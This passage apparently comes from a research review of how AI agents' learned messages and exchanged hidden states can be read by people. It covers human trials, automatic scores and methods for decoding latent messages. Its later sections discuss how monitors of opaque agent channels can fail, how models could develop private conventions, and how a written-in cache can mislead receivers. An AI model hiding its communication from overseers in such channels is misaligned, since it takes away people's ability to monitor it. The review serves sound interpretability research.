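The second equation gives the right message for "truck", although the pairs included no trucks. A person can type the word, and the agent receives a message it can interpret. If the agent had put trucks between cats and dogs, the map would have given the wrong message.

With real data, no matrix fits every pair exactly, so a program finds the one with the smallest total squared error. Determining a unique matrix takes at least as many independent pairs as the word embeddings have dimensions. That is two here, but hundreds for many real embeddings unless a program compresses them first.

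Tucker, Levy and colleagues (2022) tested translation between English and VQ-VIB messages in *Generalization and Translatability in Emergent Communication via Informational Constraints*, using simulated English speakers and trained listeners. Agents under more pressure to be informative did better on harder tasks and with unfamiliar inputs. The listeners also got better at using translated English as the codes became more complex, but this improvement stopped once the codes were about as complex as English.

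The 2025 paper describes such a test, which used 25,000 photographs, each with about 36 names that people had given it. A program took one of these names, such as "duck" or "bird", and passed its embedding through the linear map to the listener, which picked a photograph. Accuracy was higher when the agents' code was more informative, but levelled off once the code was as informative as the English names. Beyond that point, the names probably limited the listener's accuracy, because "bird" doesn't specify which bird, however finely the agents distinguish them.

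As a second measure, Tucker and colleagues took 100 photographs and checked whether those with similar messages also had similar English names. The correlation rose with the code's informativeness until the code was as informative as English, then fell. More informative codes generally continued to help the agents identify kinds of object absent from their training, so beyond that point better performance came with less resemblance to English.

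Agents that joined four stored vectors into each message found the right photograph among 32 about 60% of the time, more than three times as often as agents with one-hot or prototype messages. Tucker and colleagues found that these richer messages were less like human language. *CtD* (2026) adds that the original work on VQ-VIB did not measure whether messages were compositional, meaning that their parts combine in a regular way. If they were not, a person might have to learn each combination separately.

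### When human words change their meaning

Agents that start out with human words can lose them during training, which researchers call language drift. For example, Lazaridou and colleagues' speakers used "tree" for the ground. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) studied drift in a translation game between agents that had already learned to write natural language. When the agents were rewarded only for success, their messages could easily and radically diverge from English.

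Suppose one agent writes an English version of a foreign sentence, and a second agent has to continue from the English alone. If the first agent starts writing "cat" for every dog and the second learns to read "cat" as "dog", they lose no reward, but a person reading the English will think the sentence is about a cat.

The remedy combined a language model with visual grounding. The language model assessed how likely each message was as English, which discouraged odd grammar. It would not have flagged the cat message, because "a cat on a sofa" is good English. Visual grounding tied the messages to images, so that words had to keep their meanings. Using both gave the best communication of the constraints the researchers tried, so protecting the English did not reduce performance in the game.

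Another option, which Lazaridou and colleagues also tried, is to train the listener beforehand and then leave it unchanged. Such a listener can't learn that "tree" now means the ground, although a speaker can still exploit any mistakes it already makes.

### GLC: short messages tied to English

GLC, which Du and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, is an attempt to get good performance, short messages and readability at once. The name refers to grounding language and contrastive learning. Each agent has four training goals:

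1. **Do the task.** It learns from reward which actions to take.
2. **Compress.** An autoencoder turns 128 numbers describing the agent's observation into discrete symbols worth 32 bits, then tries to rebuild the numbers from the symbols.
3. **Match English.** Another network turns the symbols into 256 numbers. As in LangGround, training pulls these towards the embedding of what a language model said in the same situation.
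4. **Match teammates.** A contrastive loss pulls an agent's messages towards those its teammates sent within five steps of it, and away from messages in other games.

The fourth goal comes from Lo, Foerster and Sengupta (2023), in *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning*, who treat agents' messages as incomplete views of the same situation. For a message **m** and a teammate's message **h**, the loss is

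$$-\log\frac{\exp(\mathbf m\cdot\mathbf h/0.1)}{\sum_{\mathbf z}\exp(\mathbf m\cdot\mathbf z/0.1)},$$

where the sum runs over all the other messages in the batch. All vectors have length 1, so each product is a cosine. If the cosine is 0.9 with the teammate's message and 0.5 and 0.2 with two messages from other games, the loss is only 0.02. If the teammate's message also drops to 0.5, the loss is 0.72. This seems well suited to agents that describe a shared situation, but it could blur their messages when teammates need to report different things.

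The total loss is

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda_{\text{lang}}L_{\text{lang}}+\lambda_{\text{rec}}L_{\text{rec}}+\lambda_{\text{team}}L_{\text{team}}.$$

Du and colleagues set the language and teammate weights separately for each task and raise the reconstruction weight during training, from 0.01 to 0.1 in the harder predator-prey task. They describe this as exploring first and compressing later, but a message must retain more of an observation for it to be rebuilt more accurately. In VQ-VIB, reconstruction makes messages informative, and a separate term limits their complexity. GLC has no such term, so its compression comes from the 32-bit limit.

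The table shows the average number of steps each type of team needed, so lower is better. The tasks are the ones used to test LangGround:

| Method | Bits per message | Predator-prey, easier | Predator-prey, harder | Search and rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLC | 32 | 4.5 | 8.7 | 14.9 |
| LangGround | 8,192 | 5.3 | 10.8 | 19.1 |
| Autoencoder (Lin and colleagues) | 24 | 5.4 | 10.6 | 19.4 |
| VQ-VIB | 58 | 7.2 | 15.9 | 18.4 |
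| No messages | 0 | 6.6 | 19.8 | 38.3 |

GLC was fastest in all three tasks, but the autoencoder agents sent slightly fewer bits per game in each. In the easier predator-prey task, for example, they sent 130 bits and GLC agents sent 144. These figures contradict Du and colleagues' statement that GLC agents sent far less in total than agents using any other method.

GLC's messages were also closer to the language model's than LangGround's were, with cosine similarities of 0.84–0.87 compared with 0.79–0.82. Their BLEU scores, which measure overlap in wording, were 51–65 compared with 42–52. Nobody asked people to read the messages. In mixed teams, a language model again stood in for a person. GLC's largest lead over LangGround in these teams was in search and rescue, at 18.7 steps compared with 23.2, a difference of only about 1.7 standard errors.

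Du and colleagues then removed one component at a time in the harder predator-prey task:

| Version | Steps | Cosine similarity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GLC | 9.1 | 0.87 | 65 |
| No training towards English | 10.9 | 0.06 | 4 |
| No autoencoder | 11.0 | 0.84 | 56 |
| No contrastive loss | 11.3 | 0.82 | 53 |

Training towards English made the messages readable by these measures, and the agents were faster with this training than without it. The size of the speed gain is uncertain, because the paper's other results for GLC in this task range from 7.6 to 10.5 steps, depending partly on the weights. That range is larger than the effect of removing any one component.

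Changing the reconstruction weight during training, instead of fixing it at 0.1, reduced the steps from 9.6 to 8.7 and the BLEU score from 65 to 62. The drop in readability is within the margin of error. The agents also sent fewer bits in total, which Du and colleagues take as a sign of a more compressed code, but each message still took 32 bits, so the whole saving came from finishing in fewer steps.

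### When the trade-off appears

The most direct evidence on the cost of language comes from GLC agents trained with different weights on it. These are the average steps needed:

| Weight on language | Predator-prey, easier | Predator-prey, harder | Search and rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.6 | 9.9 | 22.6 |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 9.6 | 21.6 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 10.2 | 20.9 |

A moderate weight was better than a low one in every task. Raising it further slowed the agents in predator-prey, slightly in the easier version and more clearly in the harder one, but not in search and rescue. Agents in search and rescue have to coordinate rooms, colours and wire cutters, all of which English already has words for, while a predator may need to convey little more than a position. Du and colleagues did not report how readable the messages were at each weight, so pushing harder towards English may have slowed the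 predator-prey agents without making their messages any more readable.

The effect of readability on performance also depends on the method. On a 20 × 20 grid with ten predators and four prey, LangGround teams succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 58% for autoencoder agents, whose messages had no connection to English. GLC teams, whose messages were connected to English, succeeded 72% of the time, so the connection to English alone can't explain LangGround's poor result.

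Readability is most likely to reduce performance when messages are scarce, as with the passenger's two words, or when the task depends on details that people rarely name. It is least likely to do so when agents struggle to find a good code at all, because examples from human language give them a starting point. Better training methods could reduce that advantage. Agents that reliably found the best code without help would gain nothing from being guided towards English, and would still lose any distinctions that English lacks.

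## What people understood in trials and what automatic scores miss

Du and colleagues judged GLC's messages by how closely they matched a language model's sentences, and did not ask anyone to read them. One reasonable argument for this shortcut is that people already understand human language, so messages closer to it should be easier to understand, and a program can score thousands of them with little effort. The argument fails if a message can score well and still mislead or confuse people.

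According to *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026), leading language models often use constructions that English grammar allows but that people rarely use and have trouble understanding. This may be because training for coding and mathematics rewards success at those tasks, whereas human language developed under pressure to be understood.

### People as parent and child

Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, had people use a code that agents had invented. In their first task, a parent searches a 9 × 9 grid for a lost child, who can send a message about its location. Agents that learned the task together used nine prototype messages, each for a different patch of the grid. Messages that lay close together tended to stand for nearby patches (*r*² ≈ 0.5), a property that one-hot messages can't have.

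The researchers recruited 106 people online and kept the results of 76. Some used prototypes and the others used one-hot messages. Everyone played 20 games as the child and 20 as the parent, with a trained agent in the other role. The screen showed a panel of numbered tokens, one for each message, with no explanation of their meanings. For the prototype group, the layout of the tokens reflected the positions of the messages. The one-hot group saw the same layout, but the researchers shuffled the meanings of the tokens for each person.

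A person playing the child picked one token per game and then watched a replay of the agent's route. A person playing the parent saw one highlighted token and had to find the child. The table shows the average number of steps the parent took, up to a limit of 20:

| Person's role | What the person did | Prototypes | One-hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | Sent messages | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Parent | Read messages | about 12.4 | about 12.7 |

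The figures for the parent role follow from the published overall averages if both roles count equally. Prototypes made a statistically significant difference only when people sent messages. Karten and colleagues suggest this is because people keep exploring after they get a misleading message, while agents do not.

If so, the parent role was a poor test of reading, since people could find the child without understanding the token. Nobody played without messages, so the results don't show how much the messages helped in either role. The comparison may also overstate how much the prototypes helped. A shuffled layout still looks like a map, so unlike a plain list, it would have misled anyone who assumed that neighbouring tokens meant neighbouring places.

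People chose faster with practice. Senders' response times fell more steadily with prototypes (a correlation of −0.24 with the number of games played) than with one-hot messages (−0.08). Karten and colleagues interpret this as people learning the code. Getting used to the screen probably explains part of the improvement, though not the difference between the groups. But the teams' results did not clearly improve with practice, and the researchers did not ask people what the tokens meant.

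This trial is unusual in testing both directions with the same people and a code that agents invented. It did not test new messages, because people could only choose from the existing tokens.

### When fewer messages help

In a second trial, a person drove one car across a junction with five to nine cars driven by agents. No driver could see the others. The person didn't have to learn the code, because a program decoded the agents' messages and drew warning triangles where other cars were likely to be. The researchers had trained three sets of agents to send messages at different rates:

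| Messages sent | Crossings without a collision | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| At every step | 74.6% | 1.12 seconds |
| About half the time | 80.1% | 0.98 seconds |
| About 30% of the time | 79.1% | 1.16 seconds |

The differences in success were statistically significant (*p* = .026), but the calculation treats 2,408 games as independent when they came from only 126 people, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. Karten and colleagues suggest that constant messages overload people and rare ones are hard to remember.

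In *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026), 12 people rated an agent that sent messages selectively higher than versions that always or never sent them. These ratings were opinions rather than measures of performance. Scores that compare each message with human language can't detect when an agent sends too many messages, because each one may still be clear.

### Topographic similarity

Topographic similarity measures whether similar things get similar messages. *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018) defines it using two distances for each pair of items, one between their meanings and one between their messages. The score is the correlation between these two distances across all pairs. The correlation is usually Spearman's, which compares rankings.

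Here are three codes for the same four pictures:

| Picture | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | aa | bb | aa |
| Red circle | ab | ba | ab |
| Blue square | ba | ab | bb |
| Blue circle | bb | aa | ba |

The distance between two pictures is the number of features that differ, and the distance between two messages is the number of letters that differ:

| Pair | Pictures | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 |
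|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square, red circle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Blue square, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Topographic similarity** | | **1** | **1** | **−0.5** |

Agents could win every round with any of these codes. Codes 1 and 2 both have a perfect score, because renaming the letters doesn't change the distances. But a person who had learned code 1 and then read messages in code 2 would get both the colour and the shape wrong every time.

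The score is a better guide to how easily people can learn a code. Someone who knows that aa is a red square and ab a red circle will expect the second letter to show the shape. That expectation holds for the blue pictures in code 1 but fails in code 3. *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) found evidence of this in people. Pairs learned made-up words for coloured shapes and could change them while playing a referential game. Pairs whose words had higher topographic similarity communicated better, and their words for new pictures were more consistent with their existing ones. These people had shaped the words themselves, so the result may not apply to outsiders.

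Among agents, the evidence is mixed on whether topographic similarity correlates with success on new inputs. *On the Correspondence between Compositionality and Imitation in Emergent Neural Communication* (2023) cites a correlation of 0.83, but *Emergent Communication* (2022) found no relationship when agents communicated about images. *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer* (2022) calls the measure too rigid because it ignores context and the ways words change form.

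The choice of distance measures also greatly affects the score. *Emergence of Numeric Concepts in Multi-Agent Autonomous Communication* (2019) tried four combinations on one perfectly regular code and got scores of 1.00, 0.61, 0.38 and 0.24.

### Resemblance to a reference

BLEU compares a sentence with a reference sentence that somebody has supplied. It is

$$\text{BLEU}=100\,B\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4},$$

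where *pₙ* is the share of the sentence's *n*-word sequences that also appear in the reference. *B* is 1 unless the sentence is shorter than the reference, in which case it lowers the score. Suppose the reference is "Move to the red room and cut the wire":

| Sentence | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Move to the blue room and cut the wire" | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 2/6 | 60 |
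| "Head for the red room and snip the cable" | 5/9 | 3/8 | 2/7 | 1/6 | 32 |

The sentence that sends the reader to the wrong room scores almost twice as high as the correct paraphrase. A score of 60 is within the 51–65 range that Du and colleagues reported for GLC.

Similarity to a reference embedding should handle paraphrases better, but it can hide the same kind of mistake. Suppose the sentences for prey to the north and prey to the south have embeddings (3, 1) and (3, −1), which are similar because both sentences are about finding prey. An agent that sends the "north" message when the prey is to the south gets a cosine similarity of (9 − 1)/10 = 0.80, about the same as LangGround's average.

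These embeddings are invented, so they aren't evidence that LangGround's agents made such mistakes. A simple check is to also compare each message with references from other situations. In this example, the message would score 1 with the sentence for "north", revealing the mistake.

### Messages that the receiver ignores

A message can also be informative without having any effect. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two requirements for communication. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages are statistically related to what it sees or does, and positive listening means that messages change what the receiver does.

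Researchers trained two agents on games in which both saw a table of payoffs that changed every round, exchanged messages and then acted at the same time. Each agent's messages gave information about its next action, so the agents seemed to be announcing their plans. The researchers then trained agents while replacing their messages with random ones before delivery. The relationship between the messages these agents sent and their actions was about as strong, at 0.198 compared with 0.202 in the smallest games, even though the messages could not have helped.

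This relationship arose because each agent's messages and actions came from the same internal layers. Those layers learned to separate situations that call for different actions, so the messages reflected that separation too. The relationship appeared even when the researchers didn't train the message output (0.171), and it almost disappeared when they used separate networks for messages and actions (0.028).

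Lowe and colleagues measured listening by changing the message while keeping the situation fixed, then calculating how much the receiver's choice changed. In 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest, changing the message made practically no difference. The receiver could predict the sender's action about as well from the payoffs alone.

A person could learn to read such messages and correctly predict what the sender will do, but would get no response when sending one, because the receiver never learned to use them.

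Scores can also miss messages that agents do use. If a message means that the prey is in the middle of the grid, a predator on the left should go right and one on the right should go left. Averaged over many games, the message may show no relationship with either action, although both predators use it. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) therefore recommends causal tests. Lowe and colleagues warn against simply switching the messages off, because this gives the network an unfamiliar input, which can disrupt it even if the messages contained nothing useful.

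Peters and colleagues define positive listening more broadly, to include considering a message and then disregarding it. A driver may understand a warning about a distant car and rightly do nothing, so researchers running a trial have to ask people what a message means as well as watch what they do.

### Language models in place of people

LangGround and GLC were tested with a language model in the human's place. The main attraction of this substitution is its low cost. *Free Lunch for User Experience* (2025) describes 240 simulated players that each tested a game in 6.9 minutes for $0.28, or about $67 in total. The paper recommends simulated players for early design work.

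Simulations can also give realistic results. In *LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* (2025), real people took over one role in 100 tasks in which an agent had to collect information from several people. The conversations and outcomes were similar to those in full simulations. But the people only had to answer questions in ordinary language and did not have to learn a code.

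Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, found larger differences. They had 451 people play customers in 165 customer service tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. On an index of resemblance to people from 0 to 100, the best model scored 76, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The models were too cooperative. They gave all their information at once, showed little real uncertainty and adjusted without comment when the agent made a mistake, where people would object. Agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, so newer models may not close the gap.

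A model may also be unusually good at understanding messages from a similar model. Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, had GPT-4o describe one of ten invented flags, either in up to five words of ordinary language or in one word of a compact language it had made up. Neither the 15 human readers nor the models had a dictionary:

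| Reader | Ordinary language | Made-up language |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 71% |
| People | 85% | 43% |
| Average of four models | 80% | 47% |

Using GPT-4o in place of people would have overestimated their accuracy by 12 percentage points for ordinary language and 28 for the made-up language. The average of the four models was much closer, but partly because one weak model, Pixtral, lowered it by scoring only 40% and 24%. The same concern applies to LangGround's tests with GPT-4. Standard checks might not reveal such a bias. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), four sets of tests all failed to detect simulated users that gave one agent more favourable feedback, even though that feedback changed the agents' rankings.

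Language models are least informative about how long people take to learn. After two rounds of study, participants in Kouwenhoven and colleagues' experiment matched 47% of the made-up words to the right pictures, while Llama 3 70B matched 97%. The model had the whole vocabulary in its prompt, so it could look up the answer.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also paired 15 people with the model, and the two took turns sending and receiving. These pairs succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Pairs of people improved from 52% to 80% over four rounds. Pairs of models coordinated in the first round and then stopped improving, so a test with two models would have given a misleading picture of how people learn.

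Simulated partners also can't show how much effort a message takes to understand. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe pictures successfully in as few words as possible. Over repeated games with people, its descriptions of photographs became 41% shorter while people's accuracy rose. A version trained only for success was more accurate, but its descriptions were much longer and people took longer to respond to them. When GPT-5-mini replaced the human listeners, the researchers measured its accuracy but not its response time, and the wordier version would have looked better on accuracy alone.

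Language models are useful for finding designs that clearly don't work. If even a capable model can't use a code, a designer can fix it before recruiting people for a trial. But a model's success with a code is much weaker evidence that people will be able to use it.

### A trial of reading and sending

The lost-child game could provide a better test with a few changes. Each person would go through four stages:

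1. **Learning.** The person plays both roles with feedback. The researchers record how many games it takes to get eight out of ten right.
2. **Reading.** The person sees a message and marks where the child is, without being able to search. With three questions for each of nine messages, someone who guessed would have less than a 1% chance of getting eight or more of the 27 right.
3. **Sending known messages.** The person sees where the child is and picks a token. The measure is whether the agent goes straight to the right patch. In some games, the program delivers a different token from the code, to check that the agent is listening.
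4. **Sending new messages.** The researchers leave one patch out of the agents' training and the person's practice. The person then tries to direct the agent there by clicking on an empty part of the token map. This requires messages of two numbers, because a point on a flattened map doesn't determine a longer message. With agents connected to English, the person would type a phrase.

People would get no feedback after the first stage. *Math Takes Two* (2026) used a similar sequence with ten pairs of people. Each pair agreed on a code, practised it and then used it without feedback for objects and quantities they had not seen before.

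The same people have to do every stage because group averages can mislead. If half of them could only read messages and the other half could only send them, the average scores for reading and sending would both look reasonable even though nobody could do both. The main result should therefore be the share of people who pass both tests.

The researchers should also check that when a person sends a token for a patch, they would read that token as meaning the same patch. Team success alone would not show this. In about 40% of Kondylidis and colleagues' 1,000 experiments with two agents, the partners always succeeded but almost never interpreted the signals in the same way.

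A separate group should use each of three formats (a token map, a plain list of the same tokens and ordinary English), since learning one code could interfere with learning another. Some games should add a second task and vary how often messages arrive, to test how well people cope when busy. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) offers a practical model for this part. Its 119 participants each played with three agents and filled in a workload questionnaire after every round. The researchers limited the agents to the speed of an average person. Participants earned $7 to $10 each. Even at $30 each for a longer session, paying 120 people would cost $3,600.

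The agents should come from many separate training runs, because people's accuracy in Tucker and colleagues' map experiment varied widely from run to run. Researchers could then also test the automatic scores directly, by calculating each score for every run and checking whether people did better with the codes that scored higher. With ten runs, only a correlation between score and accuracy above about 0.63 would be statistically significant, so twenty or more runs would be better.

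## Whether the methods reach language models that exchange hidden states

Agents built from language models can write to one another in English, but some newer systems instead send numbers that the models compute internally, which people can't read directly. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a vector for each token at every layer of its network. These vectors are called activations, or hidden states. The model also keeps a cache of intermediate results for the tokens it has processed, so that it doesn't have to recompute them. One model can send another either its hidden states or its cache.

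Exchanging hidden states instead of tokens is attractive for its capacity and speed, but people can't read hidden states as they can tokens. According to the survey *Beyond tokens* (2026), a token contains about 15 bits of information and a single hidden state about 40,000. The 40,000 bits are how much the vector could hold, which may be far more than the receiver can use.

### One vector in place of a message

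Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, replaced a written message with a single vector:

1. The sender reads its prompt but stops at layer 26, before it has written anything.
2. The receiver reads its own prompt and pauses at the same layer.
3. A program overwrites the receiver's vector for its last token with the sender's vector for its last token.
4. The receiver runs its remaining layers and writes an answer as usual.

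In one game, the sender is given the sentence "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens" and the receiver is asked which country Alice is in. A vector from the sender replaces the receiver's vector for the end of the question, and the receiver keeps its vectors for the rest. Adding or averaging the two vectors mostly worked less well than replacing one with the other, perhaps because the result was unlike the vectors the receiver normally processes.

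| Task | Receiver alone | Text messages | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the country | 2% | 77% | 83% |
| Choosing an investment from the sender's tips | 54% | 86% | 96% |
| Formal logic | 42% | 37% | 47% |
| School mathematics | 60% | 75% | 64% |

Ramesh and Li report that exchanging activations improves on text by up to 27% with less than a quarter of the computation. The 27% is a relative gain, from 37% to 47% in formal logic. That test has only 100 questions, so the gap is about 1.4 standard errors if the two sets of answers are independent. Activations also beat text in 48 of the 57 subjects in the same collection of tests, which is better evidence. The saving in computation may be smaller in practice, because their formula assumes that a model rereads its whole prompt for every new token, which a cache avoids.

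### A code that starts from human text

The models in this experiment never trained together, so they could not have developed a private code. The sender passes on a vector it would have computed anyway to predict the next word. The sender's later layers turn such vectors into words, so the renaming problem of the three-image game does not arise in the same way.

An observer with a copy of the model can also produce translated examples, which were missing for invented codes, by running any English sentence through the model and recording the resulting vectors. These examples may help less if further training adapts the vectors to the exchange, as in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), where a trained adapter processes the hidden states of a whole reply before another agent receives them.

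### Messages from the wrong question

Before translating a message, researchers would do well to check that its content matters to the receiver. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) reports a check that swapped caches between questions. In one test, only the sender saw a list of made-up facts, such as which of four invented names went with the word "zevrlel". Receivers based on the model Qwen3-8B answered every question correctly with the right cache, but scored 23–25%, about what guessing would give, with a cache from a list that didn't contain the answer.

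On standard tests that the receiver could attempt alone, swapping in the cache from a different question usually made no detectable difference. In a set of medical questions, the swap lowered the score by only 0.4 percentage points, while replacing the cache with zeros lowered it by 14.7. The receiver evidently benefited from having any normal cache, so a reader with a perfect translation of it would have learned almost nothing about why the receiver did better.

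Whether a message's content matters depends on the task and the system. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, found that messages raised one model's score on competition mathematics by 15 points, but about 8 of those points remained when the message came from another problem. Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, split the facts needed for each question between two agents. The content clearly mattered in that test, since accuracy was 80.8% with the right message and 46.8% with one from another question.

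### Projecting a vector onto the vocabulary

The simplest way to read a hidden state is to treat it as if it came from the model's last layer. The model's output layer has a vector for every token in its vocabulary, and the tokens whose vectors best match the hidden state form a list of likely words. This method resembles LangGround's search for the nearest sentence, but it returns single tokens and requires no training.

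The most thorough test comes from *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026), which studied small models that feed six vectors back into themselves instead of writing out their reasoning. One problem asked how long someone spent on three 10-minute crosswords and eight 5-minute sudokus. The top-ranked tokens for successive vectors included the subtotals, 30 and 40, and the answer, 70.

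Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched the top ten tokens for each vector for a complete known solution. They found one in 65–93% of the problems that the models answered correctly and 24–36% of those they got wrong. They found solutions to unrelated problems only 2–8% of the time. The search could also use numbers from the question. Without those numbers, the success rate for three of the four models fell to 8–17%, because their vectors mostly showed the results of calculations and not the numbers used in them.

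A reader of real messages wouldn't have the solution to search for, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also guessed each step from the tokens, changed a number in the question and checked whether the step's result changed as expected. When every step had to pass three such checks, this produced a full solution for 67% of the most readable model's correct answers. These models had learned from written solutions, which may have made their vectors unusually readable. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025), however, found that the vectors in Coconut, one of the same methods, acted mainly as placeholders and contained little that could be read directly.

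### Recovering the sender's text

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under standard conditions, two different texts almost never give a language model exactly the same final hidden state. It also presents an algorithm that recovers the text exactly from the hidden states. Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c and the text is "ab". The algorithm runs the model on each letter, and only "a" produces the first hidden state. It then tries "aa", "ab" and "ac", and only "ab" produces the second.

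The algorithm needs the model and the hidden states at every position, so it can't decode Ramesh and Li's single vector. It also recovers only the text the sender read, so in the investment game a perfect reconstruction would give the reader the tips but not the company the sender chose based on them. And if an agent generates vectors without writing any text, the algorithm has no original text to recover.

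### Training a model to describe the vector

A third approach trains another language model to explain hidden states in English. *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced models that answer questions about hidden states. These models tend to guess, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) attributes this partly to training questions whose answers are hard to recover from those states. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a set of safety tests in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

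Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together. One describes a hidden state in English, and the other tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description. Together they form an autoencoder like the one Lin and colleagues gave their agents, except that the compressed version is text. The rebuilt hidden states scored 0.6–0.8 on a scale where 0 means always guessing the average vector and 1 means perfect reconstruction.

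The descriptions were often wrong about details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more reliable, as were claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proved that a good reconstruction score can't guarantee a readable description. The two models could swap the meanings of English words without changing the score, which is the renaming problem again. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such a private code, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction. Denamganaï found evidence of private conventions in one of two systems, but those conventions did not explain that system's main weakness.

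That weakness was telling a true account of a conversation from similar false ones. A language model acting as judge saw one true account and several versions with one or two claims changed. Denamganaï scored it from 0%, for doing no better than with a description of some other conversation, to 100%, for always ranking the true account first:

| What the judge read | Score |
|---|---|
| The conversation itself | 92–100% |
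| Autoencoder's description | 12% for one model, about 25% for the other |
| Activation Oracle's answer | 19% |
| Words from vocabulary projection | At most 7% |

The descriptions were much better for working out which conversation a vector came from. So someone monitoring agents could probably tell what a message was about, but shouldn't rely on the description for a name, a number or who did what.

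Training can reduce the errors. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) rewarded true claims and penalised false ones for a short period at the end of training. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but doing it throughout training made them vague. They also found that some kinds of information appeared less often in the descriptions as training continued, even though reconstruction improved.

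All these tests used hidden states from a single model. Ramesh and Li's messages are vectors of the same kind, so the methods should apply to them, but a describer has to match the model and layer that the vector comes from. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports, however, that describers lost little reconstruction accuracy when applied to lightly retrained versions of the original model.

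### Half text, half hidden state

Mou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyLaT*, avoid part of the problem by having agents send their conclusions as text. Each message consists of six vectors followed by a short written answer. The vectors are supposed to replace the explanation. Training has two stages:

1. One model learns to answer questions in two ways, with a written explanation and with six vectors. Training pulls its hidden states just before the answer towards the same values in both cases.
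2. Two agents learn to hold a discussion using these mixed messages.

Mou and colleagues then had groups of three agents discuss questions from eight tests over two rounds. The two comparison groups had trained on the same data:

| Messages | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 58.4% | 505 | 5.5 |
| Vectors and text | 57.8% | 72 | 1.5 |
| Vectors only, until the final answer | 56.2% | 57 | 0.7 |

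The mixed messages were almost as good as full text at about a seventh of the length, but a person who reads only the text misses all the reasoning. In one question, a man hugs people whether or not he knows them, and the agents have to say how others would feel. If an agent switches from "happy" to "uncomfortable" after receiving the other agents' messages, the reader can see the change but can't see the argument that caused it or judge whether it was any good.

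When the same agents write everything out, the reader gets an explanation, but it may not be a translation of the vectors. The first stage of training only requires the written explanation and the vectors to leave the model in a similar state just before it answers, and two quite different lines of reasoning could do that.

It is unclear how much the missing part matters to the other agents. When Mou and colleagues added moderate random noise to the vectors, the agents' accuracy stayed stable, which the researchers credit to the text. The agents may have relied mostly on each other's written answers, in which case the reader would miss little that affected the outcome. A more direct test would be to swap in vectors from another question, as Cheng and colleagues did with caches. Mou and colleagues found that the vectors clustered by the test the question came from, but this reveals only the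 topic, and they acknowledge that the vectors remain opaque.

### Writing into the channel

Sending a message is easier than reading one here, because the sender model can do the translation. A person can type a sentence, let the model process it and pass on the resulting vector or cache. The country game and the test with made-up facts worked this way, except that a program wrote the sentences. The made-up facts are especially good evidence that new messages can get through, because they paired random strings of letters the receivers had never encountered.

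When Cheng and colleagues ran the same test on three released systems, one transferred the information almost perfectly, another did so only partly, and they detected no transfer in the third. In the system with near-perfect transfer, receivers given the cache from the wrong list of facts chose the answer that fitted that list about 64% of the time, so anyone able to write into such a channel could mislead the receivers.

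Changing part of an existing message is harder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried something similar within one model, which was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". They edited the description of its hidden state to be about a mouse, converted the old and new descriptions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's state. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

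With HyLaT, a person can write ordinary text. Mou and colleagues tested groups that mixed HyLaT agents with agents that used only ordinary language, and accuracy rose as the share of HyLaT agents increased. A person could join such a group as a text-only agent does, arguing in full sentences but receiving only the others' conclusions.
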